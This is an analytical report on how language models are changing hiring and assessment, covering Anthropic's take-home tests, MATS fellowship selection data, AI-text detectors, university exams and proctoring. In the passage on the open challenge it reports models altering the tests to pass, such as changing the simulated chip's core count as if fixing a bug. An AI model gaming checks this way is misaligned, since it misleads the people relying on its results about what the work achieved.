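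Hume instead tried a harder problem from his own work, which was to turn the rows of a table of numbers on a chip into columns without different parts of the chip competing for the same memory. Claude helped him build the test in under a day. Opus 4.5 then found a solution he had not thought of, rearranging the whole computation instead of the data. Hume changed the problem to rule this out, and Claude could no longer find the most efficient program. But when he gave it more time to think, it solved that version too.

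Hume finally turned to a task unlike the job. The games studio Zachtronics makes programming puzzles in which players have only a few strange instructions and almost no memory. Hume wrote puzzles of this kind and scored candidates on how few instructions their solutions used. Opus 4.5 failed the first one he tried. He wrote more, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did confirmed that people could still beat the model. The test includes no debugging tools. Candidates can add simple print statements or have a model write a debugger in a few minutes, and the test partly measures how well they make that choice.

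### Whether realism had to go

Hume regretted that the test no longer resembled real work, but suspected that employers had to give up that realism. He reasoned that engineers on many platforms have struggled with the problems a realistic test would contain, so a model's training data includes plenty of relevant experience. People have a better chance of outperforming a model on an unfamiliar puzzle.

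This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one realistic problem that Claude solved and one set of puzzles that it did not solve. The realistic problem also does not fit the explanation perfectly. Claude's first solution to it was new to Hume, an expert who had worked on the original problem, and would not have worked in the original setting. This looks more like reasoning about the problem than recalling a known answer, and a model that can do that may soon solve strange puzzles too.

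The argument also depends on Hume needing a two-hour, unsupervised test that allowed AI and was easy to score. He says performance engineers at Anthropic now do difficult debugging, design systems, analyse performance, work out how to verify that systems are correct, and simplify Claude's code. He considers these hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. An employer that can provide both, for example in a paid trial or by watching candidates work with a model, can still use realistic tasks. Giving up realism seems reasonable for a cheap first filter on 1,000 people, but much less reasonable for the final choice among ten.

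It is also unclear whether the loss matters much. Sackett and colleagues found almost the same average validity for work samples and general cognitive tests, although the later estimate for cognitive tests is lower. Replacing a work sample with something closer to a reasoning test might therefore make little difference. The original task was also only partly realistic. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* rates it "an OK proxy" for compiler work and notes that it has no branching, no slow instructions and almost no memory conflicts. It concludes that the task works better without a time limit than as a two-hour exam.

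Hume calls the early results of the puzzle version promising. Scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work, and one of his most capable colleagues scored higher than any candidate so far. This correlation is reassuring, but employers can already see past work, and the original test was most useful for people who had little of it. The puzzles may also favour people who have played such games, which would work against Hume's aim of requiring no specialist knowledge.

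### Newer models on the published task

Several later models have attempted the task that Anthropic released. *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* accompanies a public leaderboard run by Paradigm, an investment firm. The leaderboard scores each program by its worst result on nine random inputs. Claude Fable 5, a model from mid-2026, reached 999 cycles in four hours without human guidance. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 in three hours, close to Opus 4.5's best result after many hours. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, reached 1,990 in three hours and 1,404 in 48 hours.

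Each figure comes from a single run, and Paradigm warns that other attempts may give different results. The newer models may also have learned from solutions that people posted after January. This matters little for the old test, since candidates could use those models anyway, but it makes the results a weaker guide to how the models would do on unpublished puzzles.

Humans have done well without a time limit. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) describes a fairly simple solution from February that takes 1,218 cycles, better than anything Opus 4.5 achieved. In January, Hume wrote that human experts still had an advantage over models when given enough time. Anthropic has not disclosed the best human result, so it is unclear whether Fable 5 has beaten it. However, a model working unguided for four hours now produces a better program than the 1,218-cycle solution.

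When Anthropic published the task, it invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to send in their code with a CV. Hume had rejected the same rule, that candidates must beat the model to pass, for the two-hour test. The threshold stopped being useful when the next models arrived. Fable 5 passes it easily and GLM 5.2 passes it given two days, so a result of 1,450 is now little evidence of the sender's skill. Anthropic had warned that new models might change what impressed it.

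On the first day of the open challenge, every submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. In one typical failure, a model split the work between several cores, got no speedup, found that the simulated chip had only one core, and changed that number as if correcting a bug. Anthropic then told candidates how to check that the tests were unchanged. Until then, the task had also tested, by accident, whether people would question a surprisingly good result, a skill that alignment researchers need.

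As of September 2026, Hume's account had no update on whether later models could solve the puzzles. A current model can probably solve many of them, given the progress on the older task, but outsiders cannot check because Anthropic has not published the puzzles.

### Models on standard hiring tests

Hume's test was unusually difficult, and most employers use more standard ones. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) gave 60 models 30 sample exams from an international board that certifies software testers. Two models scored at least 65%, the pass mark, on every exam. The models also answered reworded questions, which tested whether they understood the material.

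As models improve, a pass/fail exam loses its value sooner than a ranking does. In the formula, a ranking keeps some value as long as a few candidates are better than the model. A pass/fail exam stops distinguishing candidates as soon as the model passes, even if many people could score far higher.

Models did much worse on a technology company's personality questionnaire, which contained no coding. Fu and Shi (2025) concluded in *You Are Rejected!* that all twelve models they tested would fail this hiring assessment. The models rated their agreement with statements such as "I like to work under pressure" from 1 to 9, and Fu and Shi compared the ratings with reference answers. Eleven models were typically off by more than two points, largely because they agreed too readily with statements that the company wanted candidates to reject. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the reference answers, with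 a correlation of 0.78.

The study used one questionnaire and gave it to each model only once. A real candidate could also describe the company to the model and ask for answers that suit it. The result is therefore poor evidence that hiring tests are safe from models, and Fu and Shi note that models already do well on coding tests.

### Anthropic's rules for candidates

Most of Anthropic's tests have stricter rules than Hume's. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks applicants to write the first draft of their application themselves and then use Claude to refine it. Candidates may also use Claude to research the company and practise for interviews. They must complete take-homes and live interviews without it unless Anthropic gives specific permission.

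One of the page's examples of forbidden use is asking Claude to write the application answers for a job as an AI safety researcher. According to the page, the result would be generic and would include experiences the applicant never had. A reader would struggle to tell such an invented draft from one that Claude had only polished, since recruiters in the Dutch experiment could not tell which letters came from students with access to ChatGPT. The two may look alike until an interviewer asks about the details.

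Anthropic says it uses Claude to develop interview questions and analyse hiring data, but not to make hiring decisions, and it asks candidates to be equally open about their own use of AI. It describes no method of checking, so for take-homes the rule relies on honesty and puts honest candidates at a disadvantage when others break it. Hume's decision to allow AI removed this unfairness, but meant redesigning the test whenever a model caught up.

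Live interviews are easier to protect because someone is watching, but Hume still tracked how well models could answer the questions. In 2023 he wrote one that relied more on problem solving than on knowledge. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic still uses the question because its other live questions are no more resistant to models.

### A manager who stopped coding interviews

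Felix Rieseberg, an engineering manager at Anthropic, stopped giving candidates coding interviews in October 2026. *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026) says they used to be a "weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams. He no longer sees any point in them, because Claude is now better at small coding challenges and his most effective colleagues succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests.

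Even though Claude is better, an employer can still rank candidates with a live interview without AI, because each candidate's score is still *h*. Rieseberg's case depends on his other claim, that the skill the interview tests now matters less in the job. He reports that fairly new engineers are overtaking colleagues who are probably better programmers, because building things now takes much less effort and success depends less on years of knowledge.

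That may be right, but his colleagues are a misleading sample. Most of them presumably had to pass a coding interview to get their jobs, so range restriction would hide much of the relation between coding skill and success even if it were still strong. Rieseberg's new policy could eventually provide the missing evidence, if he hires people who would have failed such an interview and tracks how they do.

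The decision covers only his team, and applicants elsewhere at Anthropic will probably still face a coding round, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026). Other employers are mostly keeping their tests. In an October survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter, 62.5% of those in the information sector required a formal skills test with the initial application, and about 70% had moved such tests to supervised sessions to prevent AI use. A Google engineer replied to Rieseberg that she would rather watch candidates work with coding agents.

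Rieseberg has not settled on a replacement. TechSpot reports that, for now, he looks through CVs and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste, empathy and principled thinking. A portfolio project has no time limit or supervision, so a candidate can delegate more of it to a model than they could of any test Hume designed. The project can still show what the candidate thought was worth building if the idea was their own, but an interviewer would have to ask about the project to find out whose idea it was.

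## The MATS fellowship in 2026: what its selection data show

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a non-profit fellowship that trains alignment researchers. Many applicants are new to the field, so MATS relies heavily on forms and tests. *Applying to MATS* (MATS, 2026) describes twelve weeks of research under a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or METR. About three quarters of fellows then stay for another six to twelve months, so the fellowship also works as a long trial. The summer 2026 cohort was the largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026* page.

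### An unsigned analysis

The evidence on that cohort's selection comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 short statistical reports dated 10 May 2026. The reports use MATS's applicant records, with names removed, and their stated purpose was to help design the autumn selection. But they list no author, are on a website separate from MATS's, and include no statement about whether MATS approved their publication. Notes about things saved to "project memory" suggest that an AI coding tool did some of the work. It seems safest to treat the reports as an internal working document.

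The reports' written conclusions sometimes contradict their tables. One report states that applications explain under 25% of the variation in fellows' later ratings, but its table gives 34% and 26% for two of the three cohorts. Another concludes that a referee from government counted against an applicant, although applicants with such a referee did better than those without. Two reports give different numbers of applicants for empirical research who reached the final stage (638 and 791), though both state that mentors chose 147 of them. The tables are probably more reliable than the text, but outsiders cannot check either against the records.

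### How the summer 2026 selection worked

Each MATS mentor belongs to a stream, a group of one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Streams used to review their own applicants from the start. For summer 2026, MATS added two central stages before the streams' review.

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose broad research tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. In the second, a language model scored each application against a set of rubrics. For the empirical track, which covers experimental work, MATS combined these scores into a composite:

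0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

Technical execution was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. MATS multiplied the research score by 1, 0.85 or 0.60, depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted. In the third stage, applicants applied to particular streams, and mentors interviewed or tested them and ranked the people they would take.

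*How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The second stage eliminated 1,187 people, about twice as many as the mentors rejected, so a language model did much of the evaluation for most unsuccessful applicants.

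The reports mostly cover how well a score predicts whether at least one stream will rank an applicant, as measured by the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a better score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

*Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the composite has an AUC of 0.82 among all empirical applicants, but 0.68 among those who reached the final stage. The first figure is partly circular, because applicants with low composites rarely reached the mentors who did the ranking. The second is affected by range restriction, because earlier stages had already removed the weakest applicants.

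### How many applicants used AI to write

MATS ran the written answers through Pangram, a commercial tool that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* counts an answer as flagged if it scores 0.9 or more. Of the 2,104 applicants with text that Pangram could analyse, 772 (37%) had at least one flagged answer. The rate varied a good deal by question.

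| Text | Answers analysed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the applicant's priorities among AI risks | 1,977 | 22% |
| Empirical track, two questions | 516 and 1,072 | 38% and 33% |
| Policy and strategy track, two questions | 116 and 291 | 42% and 44% |
| Technical governance track, two questions | 111 and 236 | 51% and 51% |
| Writing samples, first and second | 378 and 307 | 7% and 12% |

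Writing samples may have lower rates because applicants often send something they wrote earlier for another purpose. The reports don't explain the high rates in technical governance.

The question about AI risks had the widest coverage. Mentors later ranked 5.1% of the 430 applicants whose answer to it was flagged, and 9.7% of the 1,546 whose answer scored 0. One applicant's answer scored in between. The gap of 4.6 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

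The report's AUC was 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.61) when based on each applicant's highest score on any answer. Because nearly every score was close to 0 or 1, we can treat the measure as having only two values. The AUC is then approximately ½ + (*u* − *r*)/2, where *u* is the flagged share of unranked applicants and *r* the flagged share of ranked ones. With an overall rate of 37%, an AUC of 0.57 implies that about 38% of unranked applicants had a flagged answer, compared with about 23% of those a mentor ranked, or roughly forty people.

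### A penalty for AI, or weaker applications

At least three things could produce this gap. Mentors may mark down text that sounds like a language model, even when the ideas are good. The model's ideas may be worse than the applicant's would have been. Or the people who delegate their answers may be weaker or less interested, and would have done badly in their own words too. The AUC of 0.57 only measures how often flags and rankings go together, so it is consistent with any of these explanations.

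The other figures add a little evidence. Applicants with a flagged answer about AI risks averaged 1.47 on the composite, against 1.69 for the rest. A language model produced the scores behind the composite, so part of this disadvantage arose before any mentor could react to the style. Among empirical applicants who reached the final stage, the AUC was 0.55 (interval 0.51 to 0.59). The report concludes that most of the effect comes earlier in the process, but this interval overlaps heavily with the one for all applicants. The report also recommends a clearer policy because the "current implicit penalty seems to work", although it acknowledges earlier that it cannot establish whether there was a penalty.

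Some readers do penalise AI text. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to accept correction), a grantmaker explains that obviously AI-written text counts against an applicant. It could mean that the applicant is busy with research or not fluent in English, which the grantmaker minds less. It could also mean that the applicant lacks motivation, cannot write better than the model, or cannot see how bad the draft is. Such a reader's penalty is a guess about the applicant's ability, so even asking mentors for their reasons would not fully separate the explanations.

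MATS could test whether a model's writing style lowers mentors' ratings by having a model reword a random half of the human-written answers, without changing their content, and comparing the ratings of the two halves. If the reworded answers received lower ratings, the style would be responsible.

### How often the detector is wrong

AI-text detectors got a bad reputation in 2023, when researchers tried seven of them on essays Chinese students had written for an English-language exam. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays as AI-written. Non-native writers tend to use more predictable wording, which is also common in AI-generated text.

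Pangram does far better in recent tests. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found error rates near zero. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors on passages by language models and on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged none of the human passages and Originality.ai flagged 19, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram's fourth version flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should have had no AI text.

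These rates are too low to explain the MATS figures. MATS analysed about 5,000 answers, and Pangram flagged about 1,400. At the rate for web pages, fewer than one of those flags would be false. Finding no errors in 495 passages is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which would still mean only about 30 false flags. In its analysis, MATS does not say which version of Pangram it used, but an older version would have to be far worse to change this conclusion.

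There is less evidence on non-native writers. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032% on their writing, compared with 0.01% in general. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested 13 public detectors on non-native academic English, but Pangram was not among them. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that after the 2023 study, the detection company Turnitin reported significantly more errors for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Pangram's direct comparison with Turnitin used longer texts, while MATS's current long-form questions call for 200 to 600 words. The same 2026 paper on autistic writing mentions anecdotal reports of detectors and people mistaking such writing for AI, so non-native writers may not be the only group at risk.

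Even a correct flag is good evidence only about who chose the words, and much weaker evidence about who did the thinking. Someone who works out an answer alone and then asks a model to fix the English may submit text that really is AI-written, although the ideas are their own. The MATS report warns of this for non-native applicants in particular, and about half of all fellows come from outside the United States. Partial AI use is also harder to classify. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, wrongly flagged very few essays from before ChatGPT when only the label "AI" counted as a flag, but noticeably more when "mixed" counted as well.

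Missed cases are probably more common than false alarms. In Epoch AI's test, the detectors missed at most 0.7% of ordinary AI text, but Pangram missed 10.1% when the model imitated a particular author's style. An applicant can get the same effect by giving a model some of their own writing to imitate. The share of applicants who had AI-written wording somewhere is therefore more likely to be above 37% than below it.

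### A test of research taste

Many empirical streams asked applicants to take a test of research taste. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a two-part exercise in which applicants assess a research direction in an invented scenario about nanobots. The paper covers 393 people who took the test.

| Result | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
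| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misuse of AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The work test score had an AUC of 0.63 (interval 0.57 to 0.69), about the same as the composite's 0.62 for the same people. Ranked applicants and the others had heavily overlapping scores, with averages of 54.2 and 50.4 in *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*. The test barely correlates with the composite (0.03), so it seems to measure something the application form doesn't. In *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, using both raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, although the interval for the improvement just includes zero.

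The 24 applicants flagged for misusing AI scored as well as the top tier. This suggests that a language model in early 2026 could already write excellent answers to a test of research judgment, which one might expect to be the hardest skill to delegate. If about half of the top tier beat the flagged group's average, a model working alone did better than about 93% of the other test-takers. If everyone had submitted the model's answer whenever it beat their own, the test could have ranked only about one pair of applicants in seven, by the formula used for Anthropic's take-home (1 − *q*², with *q* = 0.93). This estimate is rough, because some of the 24 may have been strong researchers who improved on the model's answers.

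Catching these 24 people preserved some of the test's value. With the results grouped into tiers, the AUC is about 0.63 without them, and it would have been about 0.60 if MATS had missed them and put them in the top tier. The reports do not explain how MATS found them or how many others it missed. Anyone it missed probably scored in the sixties too, so undetected misuse would be concentrated in the top tier, where it does the most harm.

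Streams ranked only three of the 24 (12%). The report attributes this to mentors discounting high scores when they had evidence of misuse. This is plausible, because streams ranked 47% of honest applicants with similar scores, and chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference. But mentors also saw these applicants' other materials, which may have been weak. Twenty-four applicants are too few to tell whether misuse made an applicant less likely to be ranked than test-takers overall, 26% of whom were ranked.

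Each stream could choose whether to use the test. Finalists who took it had higher composites than those who did not (2.68 against 2.25 on average), and streams ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the others. According to the report, this inflates the AUC of 0.63. That seems doubtful, because the AUC compares test-takers only with each other, and filtering a group usually lowers such a figure. A more serious problem is that the mentors who asked for the test presumably looked at the results before ranking people, in which case the AUC partly reflects the test's influence on the rankings.

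### Which predictors held up

Mentors' rankings show what mentors wanted in a fellow, and the mentors could be wrong. A more useful test is whether a predictor is also related to a fellow's later work, or at least to an assessment designed by someone other than the mentors. The analysis predates the summer 2026 fellowship, so this test relies mainly on earlier cohorts.

| Predictor | Relation to selection | Relation to a later or outside measure |
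|---|---|---|
| Coding test, three earlier cohorts | AUC 0.70 to 0.78 | Correlation with mentors' later ratings: −0.18 to 0.02 |
| Referee from an AI safety organisation | 19.6% ranked, against 7.2% of others | Average later rating 7.65, against 7.31 (earlier cohort) |
| Composite score | AUC 0.68 among finalists | Correlation with a five-hour take-home: 0.05 |
| Research-taste test | AUC 0.63 | No data yet |
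| AI-flagged text | AUC 0.57 | No data yet |

The coding test, a standard one from the company CodeSignal, looks like the weakest of the selection measures. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that applicants with high scores were much more likely to get in, partly because MATS used the scores in selection and gave a zero to anyone caught cheating. But among the 57 to 71 fellows per cohort with both a score and a rating, those with high scores were rated no higher. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

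That conclusion may go slightly too far. An applicant with a poor coding score usually had to be strong in other ways to get in, which lowers the correlation between coding scores and performance among those admitted. If selection as a whole had a correlation of 0.5 with performance, then given the admission rates and AUCs in these cohorts, a coding test with a true validity of 0.3 should have shown an average correlation of about 0.13 among fellows, and one with a validity of 0.2 about 0.01. The actual average is −0.09, and chance typically moves it by about 0.07 in either direction. A validity of 0.3, about the average for work samples in other jobs, therefore looks unlikely, but 0.2 is hard to rule out. All three cohorts applied when language models could write working code, so the test may have predicted performance better before then.

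References were somewhat more predictive. In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, the 250 applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation had the highest ranking rate of any group. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows in the previous cohort with this type of referee also got slightly higher ratings, but the referee's workplace added no predictive value beyond reviewers' scores of the application. Fellows with a referee from academic AI research got lower ratings than others (7.18 against 7.67), which suggests that a prestigious connection is not enough to predict a high rating. Both reports cover only where referees worked, and what they wrote could be more informative.

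Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream with a five-hour research-engineering take-home, which they designed independently of MATS's rubric and which therefore provides an external check. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the take-home results of the 87 people who completed it. The interval runs from −0.17 to 0.26, and all 87 had already passed several filters, so a moderately useful composite could have produced this result. The take-home may itself be vulnerable to language models, which would partly explain a low correlation.

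Reviewers' judgments seem to have predicted mentors' ratings best. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, coding scores, education and other background details explained 8% of the variation in one cohort's ratings. When the report added reviewers' scores for research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation for the next two cohorts, the share rose to 34% and 26%. Some of that is due to chance, because with at least seven predictors and only 55 to 67 fellows, random numbers would explain more than a tenth of the variation. After a standard adjustment for this, the two figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.35 to 0.5.

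The report is too pessimistic when it concludes from these results that ranking the strongest applicants is "largely guesswork". The upper end of the range is close to the 0.47 that Sackett and colleagues calculated for combinations of common hiring methods.

### How good the ratings are

All of this depends on whether mentors' ratings measure research performance. Mentors scored fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounted for 60% to 69% of the variation in these scores. Good researchers may be good at all four, but mentors may also give fellows they like high scores on everything. Mentors had also chosen the fellows they rated.

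The results differ for other measures of success. Reviewers score a research plan that each fellow writes during the programme. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that these scores correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts, and hardly at all with later publications. If two assessments of the same people's work agree so little, no application form can predict both well.

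Publications are more objective but slow to appear. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application data to predict whether fellows would publish, and achieved an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78. It tested each model on the same 21 to 87 people used to fit it, so the AUC for new applicants would probably be lower. For the two most recent cohorts, the strongest predictor was the applicant's publication record, which is little use for choosing among newcomers.

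Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before summer 2026, while language models improved greatly. This is only limited reassurance that AI-assisted applications have not severely lowered the quality of the intake, because mentors probably rate fellows against others they have recently seen. Fellows can also use AI in their research, which could hide a decline in what they can do alone.

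### Changes for later cohorts

MATS's *Frequently asked questions* now explicitly forbid using a language model to write any part of an application unless a particular form or test allows it, and warn that MATS monitors for this and may disqualify people. The May analysis had called for a more explicit policy, so the 37% should not be read as a count of people who knowingly broke a rule. The new rule protects honest applicants better than a ban without any checks, such as Anthropic's for most take-homes. But a false flag that once might have only reduced an applicant's credibility could now end the application. Detection will probably also get harder, since those who still use a model have more reason to disguise it.

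For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS added a 20-minute reasoning test to the first stage, covering numerical literacy, probability and spatial reasoning. It resembles a short test of general cognitive ability, which predicts performance only moderately in other jobs. It should be less sensitive than an essay to an applicant's English. But current models can solve most questions of this kind, and a text detector can't identify a numerical answer that came from a model, so the test's usefulness depends heavily on whether anyone supervises it.

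Applicants to the empirical track who pass the first stage take one or two central assessments of research taste and technical skill before they choose streams. Previously, only some streams used the taste test. Central testing fixes this and will make the next set of results easier to interpret. MATS kept a coding assessment, which takes three to five hours, despite advice to drop coding from selection altogether. Mentors can still add their own interviews and tests.

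The coding test had already changed by the autumn 2026 round. One successful applicant described a task of about 90 minutes that mostly involved writing good evaluations of a language model's output, which is much closer to an evaluator's job than solving a standard programming puzzle. The test came with a built-in AI assistant, which the applicant found so weak that they spent much of the time struggling with it. Giving everyone the same assistant makes scores comparable only if nobody uses a better model in another window. The applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range, but still got an offer after a 25-minute interview. The interview included presenting a paper received the day before and discussing the research ideas in the application.

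## Supervised tests: evidence from university exams and remote proctoring

MATS had to infer from the wording of an answer whether the applicant had written it. Researchers at the University of Reading instead submitted a language model's answers to real exams to test whether the markers would notice. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which took place in summer 2023. The researchers created accounts for 33 invented psychology students and submitted 63 scripts by GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, alongside 1,134 from real students.

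Students took these exams at home, with their notes and the internet. In some modules they wrote four answers of up to 200 words in two and a half hours, and in others they had eight hours for a 1,500-word essay. The rules did not allow AI. The researchers gave GPT-4 each question with a standard instruction and used whatever it produced, changing only the formatting and any list of references. The markers did not know about the experiment, though nearly all knew students might be using ChatGPT.

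Markers raised concerns about four of the 63 scripts (6%) and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. With so few scripts, the true rate could be from about 2% to 15%. The rate might be lower for real students who use AI, since they could edit the text to hide its origin. The results also don't include how often markers raised concerns about real students' scripts. If that rate was also 6%, the markers did no better than chance at telling the two kinds of script apart.

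The AI scripts scored about five percentage points higher than the students' scripts, just over half the distance between two degree classes. Only 16% of students' scripts beat the typical AI script in the same module. If every student had submitted the better of their own answer and GPT-4's, the exams could have ranked only about 29% of pairs of students, by the same calculation as for Anthropic's take-home. Some of the 1,134 students had probably used a model too, so the real exams may already have lost some of their ability to rank students.

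GPT-4 did worse than the students in one of the five modules, the only one from the final year. That result rests on three essays, so it is weak evidence that advanced questions offered some protection, and Scarfe and colleagues are cautious about drawing conclusions from it. Current models are so much better than GPT-4 that its grades are now only of historical interest. The markers' failure to recognise AI text, even though they had been warned about it, is probably still relevant.

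### What English universities have changed since

The Office for Students, England's university regulator, and Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching, spoke to more than 300 students and staff at over 120 institutions between June and September 2026. *Making AI work for students* (Office for Students, 2026) concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the skills the work is supposed to test. Detection tools are not reliable enough to prevent this, and a university usually cannot establish whether a student followed its AI policy. Some universities have responded with more closed-book exams, presentations and other assessments in controlled settings. These findings come from conversations and case studies, so they cannot update the Reading figures.

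The university regulator, the Office for Students (OfS), now advises that assessments designed to keep AI out will often be the most effective. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that this advice was the regulator's first detailed account of how universities might respond. Objections followed within a week. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argued that universities could make assessment secure without scrapping coursework. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost called exams without technology a poor test of students' skills. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, found the conclusions fairly obvious and thought universities needed practical help more, since most are redesigning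 their assessments with little money and no clear plan to follow.

Rust's objection matters less for hiring than for teaching. Students learn from coursework even when its marks are unreliable, but an employer gets little from a take-home test that no longer distinguishes between applicants. The provost's objection, however, applies fully to hiring, because an employer wants to know how well someone will do a job that involves technology.

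### How much supervision changes scores and rankings

*A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments* (Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs, 2020) pooled 49 studies with about 100,000 participants. People scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without supervision (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31). *Influence of Proctored Remote Versus Onsite Assessment on Candidate Scores* (Campion, Campion and Strah, 2025) reports a gap of 0.27 for tests with important consequences.

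The effect of a 0.20 gap on hiring depends on who gains. If everyone gained 0.20, the ranking would not change. The table below shows two other ways of producing the same gap, for an employer that takes the top 5% of applicants. It assumes that unaided scores follow a normal distribution and that weak and strong applicants are equally likely to cheat.

| | Nobody cheats | 40% cheat and gain 0.5 | 10% cheat and gain 2.0 |
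|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain across all applicants | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with unaided scores | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Cheats among those chosen | 0% | 65% | 79% |
| Average unaided score of those chosen | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

A few people who gain a large advantage by cheating seriously lower the quality of the candidates selected, while widespread minor cheating hardly affects it. In the past, most people who cheated probably gained only a little from looking up some answers. A language model that can complete the whole test gives a much larger advantage, so the average score gap in older studies is a poor guide to the harm cheating does now.

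The direct evidence on rankings is mixed. A 2018 version of the meta-analysis by Steger and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.58 between supervised and unsupervised scores, but from just five studies with 1,280 participants. Even supervised tests don't rank people identically twice, so the useful benchmark is how well two supervised tests agree. *Comparing Proctored and Unproctored Cognitive Ability Testing in High‐Stakes Personnel Selection* makes this comparison for 537 candidates for the Norwegian Armed Forces. Their scores on an unsupervised test at home agreed with supervised scores about as well as two sets of supervised scores agreed with each other. The home test was adaptive, choosing questions based on earlier answers, which makes answers harder to share. Candidates may also have cheated less if they expected to be tested under supervision too.

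Chan and Ahn (2023) found something similar at an American university that moved its exams online partway through spring 2020. Across 18 courses and nearly 2,000 students, those who did well in supervised exams also tended to do well in unsupervised ones. But that study and the meta-analysis predate ChatGPT, and the Norwegian study compares test locations rather than the effect of a model's help. They show that unsupervised people with a search engine mostly kept their places in the ranking, but it would be unwise to assume the same of unsupervised people with a current language model.

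Language models have also changed which questions are most vulnerable to cheating. In the meta-analysis, supervision mattered less for questions that were hard to research on the internet, so employers could reduce cheating by asking for reasoning instead of facts, but language models can now supply the reasoning too. Early studies reviewed by Campion and colleagues found that ChatGPT did well on verbal tests, slightly raised scores on questions about handling situations at work, and considerably raised scores in video interviews recorded without an interviewer. It did less well on some quantitative tests, but current models can solve most questions of that kind.

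ChatGPT also did very well on personality questionnaires, which employers had considered fairly safe to leave unsupervised because supervision doesn't stop candidates from faking their answers. But Fu and Shi's twelve models failed a company's questionnaire, so the result probably depends on what the employer is looking for and how much information the model has about it. Campion and colleagues suggest that AI may have made all unsupervised tests inadvisable for important decisions. They also cite a 2012 simulation in which an employer made better hires despite more cheating if testing at home attracted enough extra applicants. That argument is weaker now that candidates can gain more by cheating and many employers already have more applications than they can read.

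### Test centres, live video and monitoring software

An employer can bring candidates to an office or test centre, have someone watch them live over video, or use software that records the session and flags unusual behaviour.

| | Office or test centre | Live video | Automated software |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can establish | Who took the test and most of what they used | Who took it and what the camera and shared screen showed | Whether the recording contains something unusual |
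| Main cost | Travel, rooms and staff | A supervisor's time | Licences, and staff to review flags |
| False accusations | Least likely, since staff can look and ask | Fairly unlikely, since the supervisor can ask at once | Most likely, especially if nobody reviews the flags |
| Hardest for | People who live far away, or whose health or caring duties make travel difficult | People without a quiet room or a good connection | People whose ordinary movements look unusual, including some disabled candidates |

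The entries for automated software are mostly inference, because good figures on how often it flags honest people are hard to find. Even fairly accurate software could do a lot of harm if an employer rejected everyone it flagged. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates cheat, and the software flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 40 cheats and about 48 honest people, so most of the rejected candidates would be honest.

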